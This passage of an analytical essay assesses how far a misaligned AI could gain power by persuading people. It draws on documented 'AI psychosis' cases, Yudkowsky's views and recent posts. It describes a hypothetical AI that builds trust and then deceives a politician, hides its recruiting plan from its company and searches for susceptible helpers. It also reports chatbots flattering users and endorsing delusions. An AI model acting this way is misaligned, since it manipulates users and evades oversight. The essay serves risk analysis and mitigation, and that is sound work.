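A huge audience therefore helps with tasks that anyone can do, such as posting a manifesto or joining a protest. It helps little with a task that requires a key to a particular laboratory, unless the AI can persuade quite ordinary people. The cases show that some people believe some false stories, but they don't come close to showing that one in 100 would believe a story that an AI might need somebody to believe.

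Important decisions also tend to need more than one person's agreement. If one official in 100 would act on the story, the chance that three officials, deciding independently, would all act on it is one in a million. In 2002, Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of guards but said he did not have time to run anything so complicated.

In the documented cases, the chatbot did not choose its users. Most had opened the app for their own reasons. Blake Lemoine's job might have been useful to an AI, but he was talking to LaMDA because Google had assigned him to test it.

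### Searching for people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could back many human helpers and concentrate on those who made progress, so it may not need to choose one person in advance. The post cites "AI psychosis" as clear evidence that existing chatbots can "hack" people, some of whom ruin their lives for no real gain. People also tell chatbots a great deal about their jobs, beliefs and loneliness, which would make suitable helpers easier to find.

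An AI looking for susceptible users would still have the same difficulty OpenAI has in picking out dangerous ones, because such people are so rare that even a low error rate produces mostly false matches. Suppose it could identify nine in ten of the 1,200 susceptible people in the earlier example, but also wrongly picked one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would find 1,080 susceptible people and about 1.2 million who would not act on the story, or about 1,100 failed approaches for every success. Some of the people who didn't act would take screenshots, and the company would have logs of the conversations, so the attempts could be discovered.

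A careful AI could reduce the risk by starting with hints and harmless favours, as a cult recruiter might, and dropping anyone who didn't respond. It would have to remember its plan across many conversations and hide it from the company. Nothing in the published transcripts suggests that chatbots have done this.

The search also depends on access to very many people. The sealed AI of 2002 could talk only to its programmers, so it could not have looked for a susceptible stranger. Today's chatbots have more than a billion users because companies have offered them to as many people as they can. If the portfolio argument is right, limiting whom an untrusted system can talk to would remove much of the danger, even if it were just as persuasive.

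*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could gain power more directly by winning over the leaders of an AI company, who already expect good things from AI and whose products reach almost everyone. But this is speculation about particular people's characters, and no case supports it. A company's leaders also have boards, colleagues and rivals who could oppose them. When Lemoine took LaMDA's side, his employer put him on leave.

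### Being useful

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from 2026, argues that the danger of AI persuasion comes from a source that is nearly always right, and that people are wrong to picture a salesman instead. In its invented example, a busy politician relies on an AI that has given him excellent advice for years. Ignoring its warning about an infrastructure bill once cost his state $40 million. Now the AI tells him that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. A think-tank report and a flood of emails seem to confirm this, but the AI helped bring about both.

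This is a better answer to the problem of the chosen person than searching for susceptible strangers. The politician doesn't have to be lonely or ill. He uses the AI because of his job, and he has good reason to trust it. The post's claim about what he would believe is fairly modest. A disloyal adviser is plausible, and the post expresses doubt that an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. The AI could also remove the independence that protected the three officials, because if all three consulted the same assistant, their agreement would be worth little more than one opinion.

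Brooks and Eugene Torres also came to trust ChatGPT through ordinary tasks before it misled them. Their experience supports the first half of the politician's story, in which usefulness builds trust. But nobody has found a chatbot that gave good advice for a long time in order to deceive someone later, which is the part that would require strategy. If this happened, it would probably not appear among the cases, because a politician who dismisses an adviser looks normal, whereas a relative may notice a man who hardly sleeps and writes to the security services.

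The politician's AI also has much more than a text-only channel, because it filters his mail and helps write what his staff read. The post recommends that the AIs used across a government not share one large memory, and that rival systems check each other. According to the post, hearing the truth would probably not be enough, because people often keep false beliefs even when others try to correct them. Still, the adviser works down the corridor and can defend himself, unlike the imaginary agents that Brooks looked for through his curtains.

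### Errands that fail

*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* notes that people often cite "AI psychosis" to show how easily AI can influence someone. It contrasts talking a shopper into a brand of toothpaste with persuading military officials to attack another country, and discusses how easy it is to manipulate people consistently. A plan that depends on several people is very sensitive to how reliably each one can be persuaded. If it needs five people in different roles, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing (about the size of the effect in the second petition experiment), the chance that all five agree is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000.

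If the AI could approach ten candidates for each role, the chance of filling all five would be

(1 − 0.8^10)^5 ≈ 57%.

This is the best case for the portfolio argument, because being able to replace people turns a hopeless plan into one that is likely to succeed. But it assumes that ten people could fill each role and that nobody who refuses reports the attempt. It also assumes that people are as willing to join a conspiracy as to sign a petition, which is almost certainly false.

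Training could make an AI more reliable at persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations, each of which would give the model feedback on what worked. That is plenty of practice at changing the opinions people report, but practice at getting them to do something drastic is much harder to obtain.

According to the same post, brain damage can make a person believe that impostors have replaced his family, but giving someone a specific belief of one's choosing is much harder. This weakens the evidence from delusions, because secret missions and hidden surveillance are common themes in psychosis without any chatbot. A chatbot that pushes a vulnerable man towards them may be pushing him where he was already inclined to go, and it might not succeed with a belief about, say, a bank's transfer codes. The author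 adds one worrying exception: a person's sense of whom to trust may be easy to disturb, which would fit Stein-Erik Soelberg's suspicion of his mother.

Even when a chatbot persuaded someone completely, the task they took on usually accomplished nothing, because there was no truck for Gavalas to intercept and no broken encryption for Brooks to report. An AI's words have to be accurate as well as persuasive to give it power.

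A more capable system would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind. With access to shipping records, it could send its helper to a real truck, but it would then be relying on more than conversation. An AI limited to text conversations can check its beliefs about the world only by asking people, and a man who thinks he is at war with federal agents is a poor source of information. If the AI had money as well as shipping records, it would have little need for a deluded helper, because it could pay a courier £20 to collect a parcel without convincing the courier that it was conscious.

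### From acts to lasting power

Yudkowsky and Soares point to the users who demanded GPT-4o's return in 2025. They write that the model was only flattering people by reflex, and that a smart AI that was really trying could therefore do far more. But the campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for only about six more months, and OpenAI had the power to decide whether to offer it throughout.

The people in these cases also did not form a group. Brooks, Torres and Gavalas each followed a different story and, as far as anyone knows, never worked together. The users who posted for the Spiral Personas came closest to a movement, and they mostly produced manifestos and forums. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thinks a large following is unnecessary, because five capable people who trusted each other through a shared AI could be formidable. That is plausible, but it again requires particular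 people with particular skills.

The post's own examples are Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could also wait. The post answers the objection that such men were merely lucky by noting that Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans long before they carried them out. But both men had parties, newspapers and armed followers, and neither took power by talking to one person at a time. Their careers show what persuasion can do for someone who also commands an organisation. An AI that worked through a human leader would also risk being ignored once the leader had become a dictator and no longer needed its advice.

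The post begins with a friend's objection that societies adapt to new tricks, whereas software stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. The chatbot cases are some evidence for this. Within about a year of the first widely read stories, users had set up a support group, doctors had begun to ask patients about chatbots, and newer models from OpenAI were less likely to endorse delusions. But all of these people were responding to visible harm, and the chatbots were not trying to avoid detection.

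Caplan raised a more physical difficulty when Wiblin asked him whether an AI might help a small team make a dangerous virus. He answered that such projects need many things at once, and more of one can't easily make up for a lack of another. Someone in an ordinary town who got perfect instructions for a nuclear bomb from an AI still would not have the materials. This is a strong argument against an AI whose only helpers are people like Gavalas, but a weaker one against an AI that had won the trust of somebody who already worked in a well-stocked laboratory.
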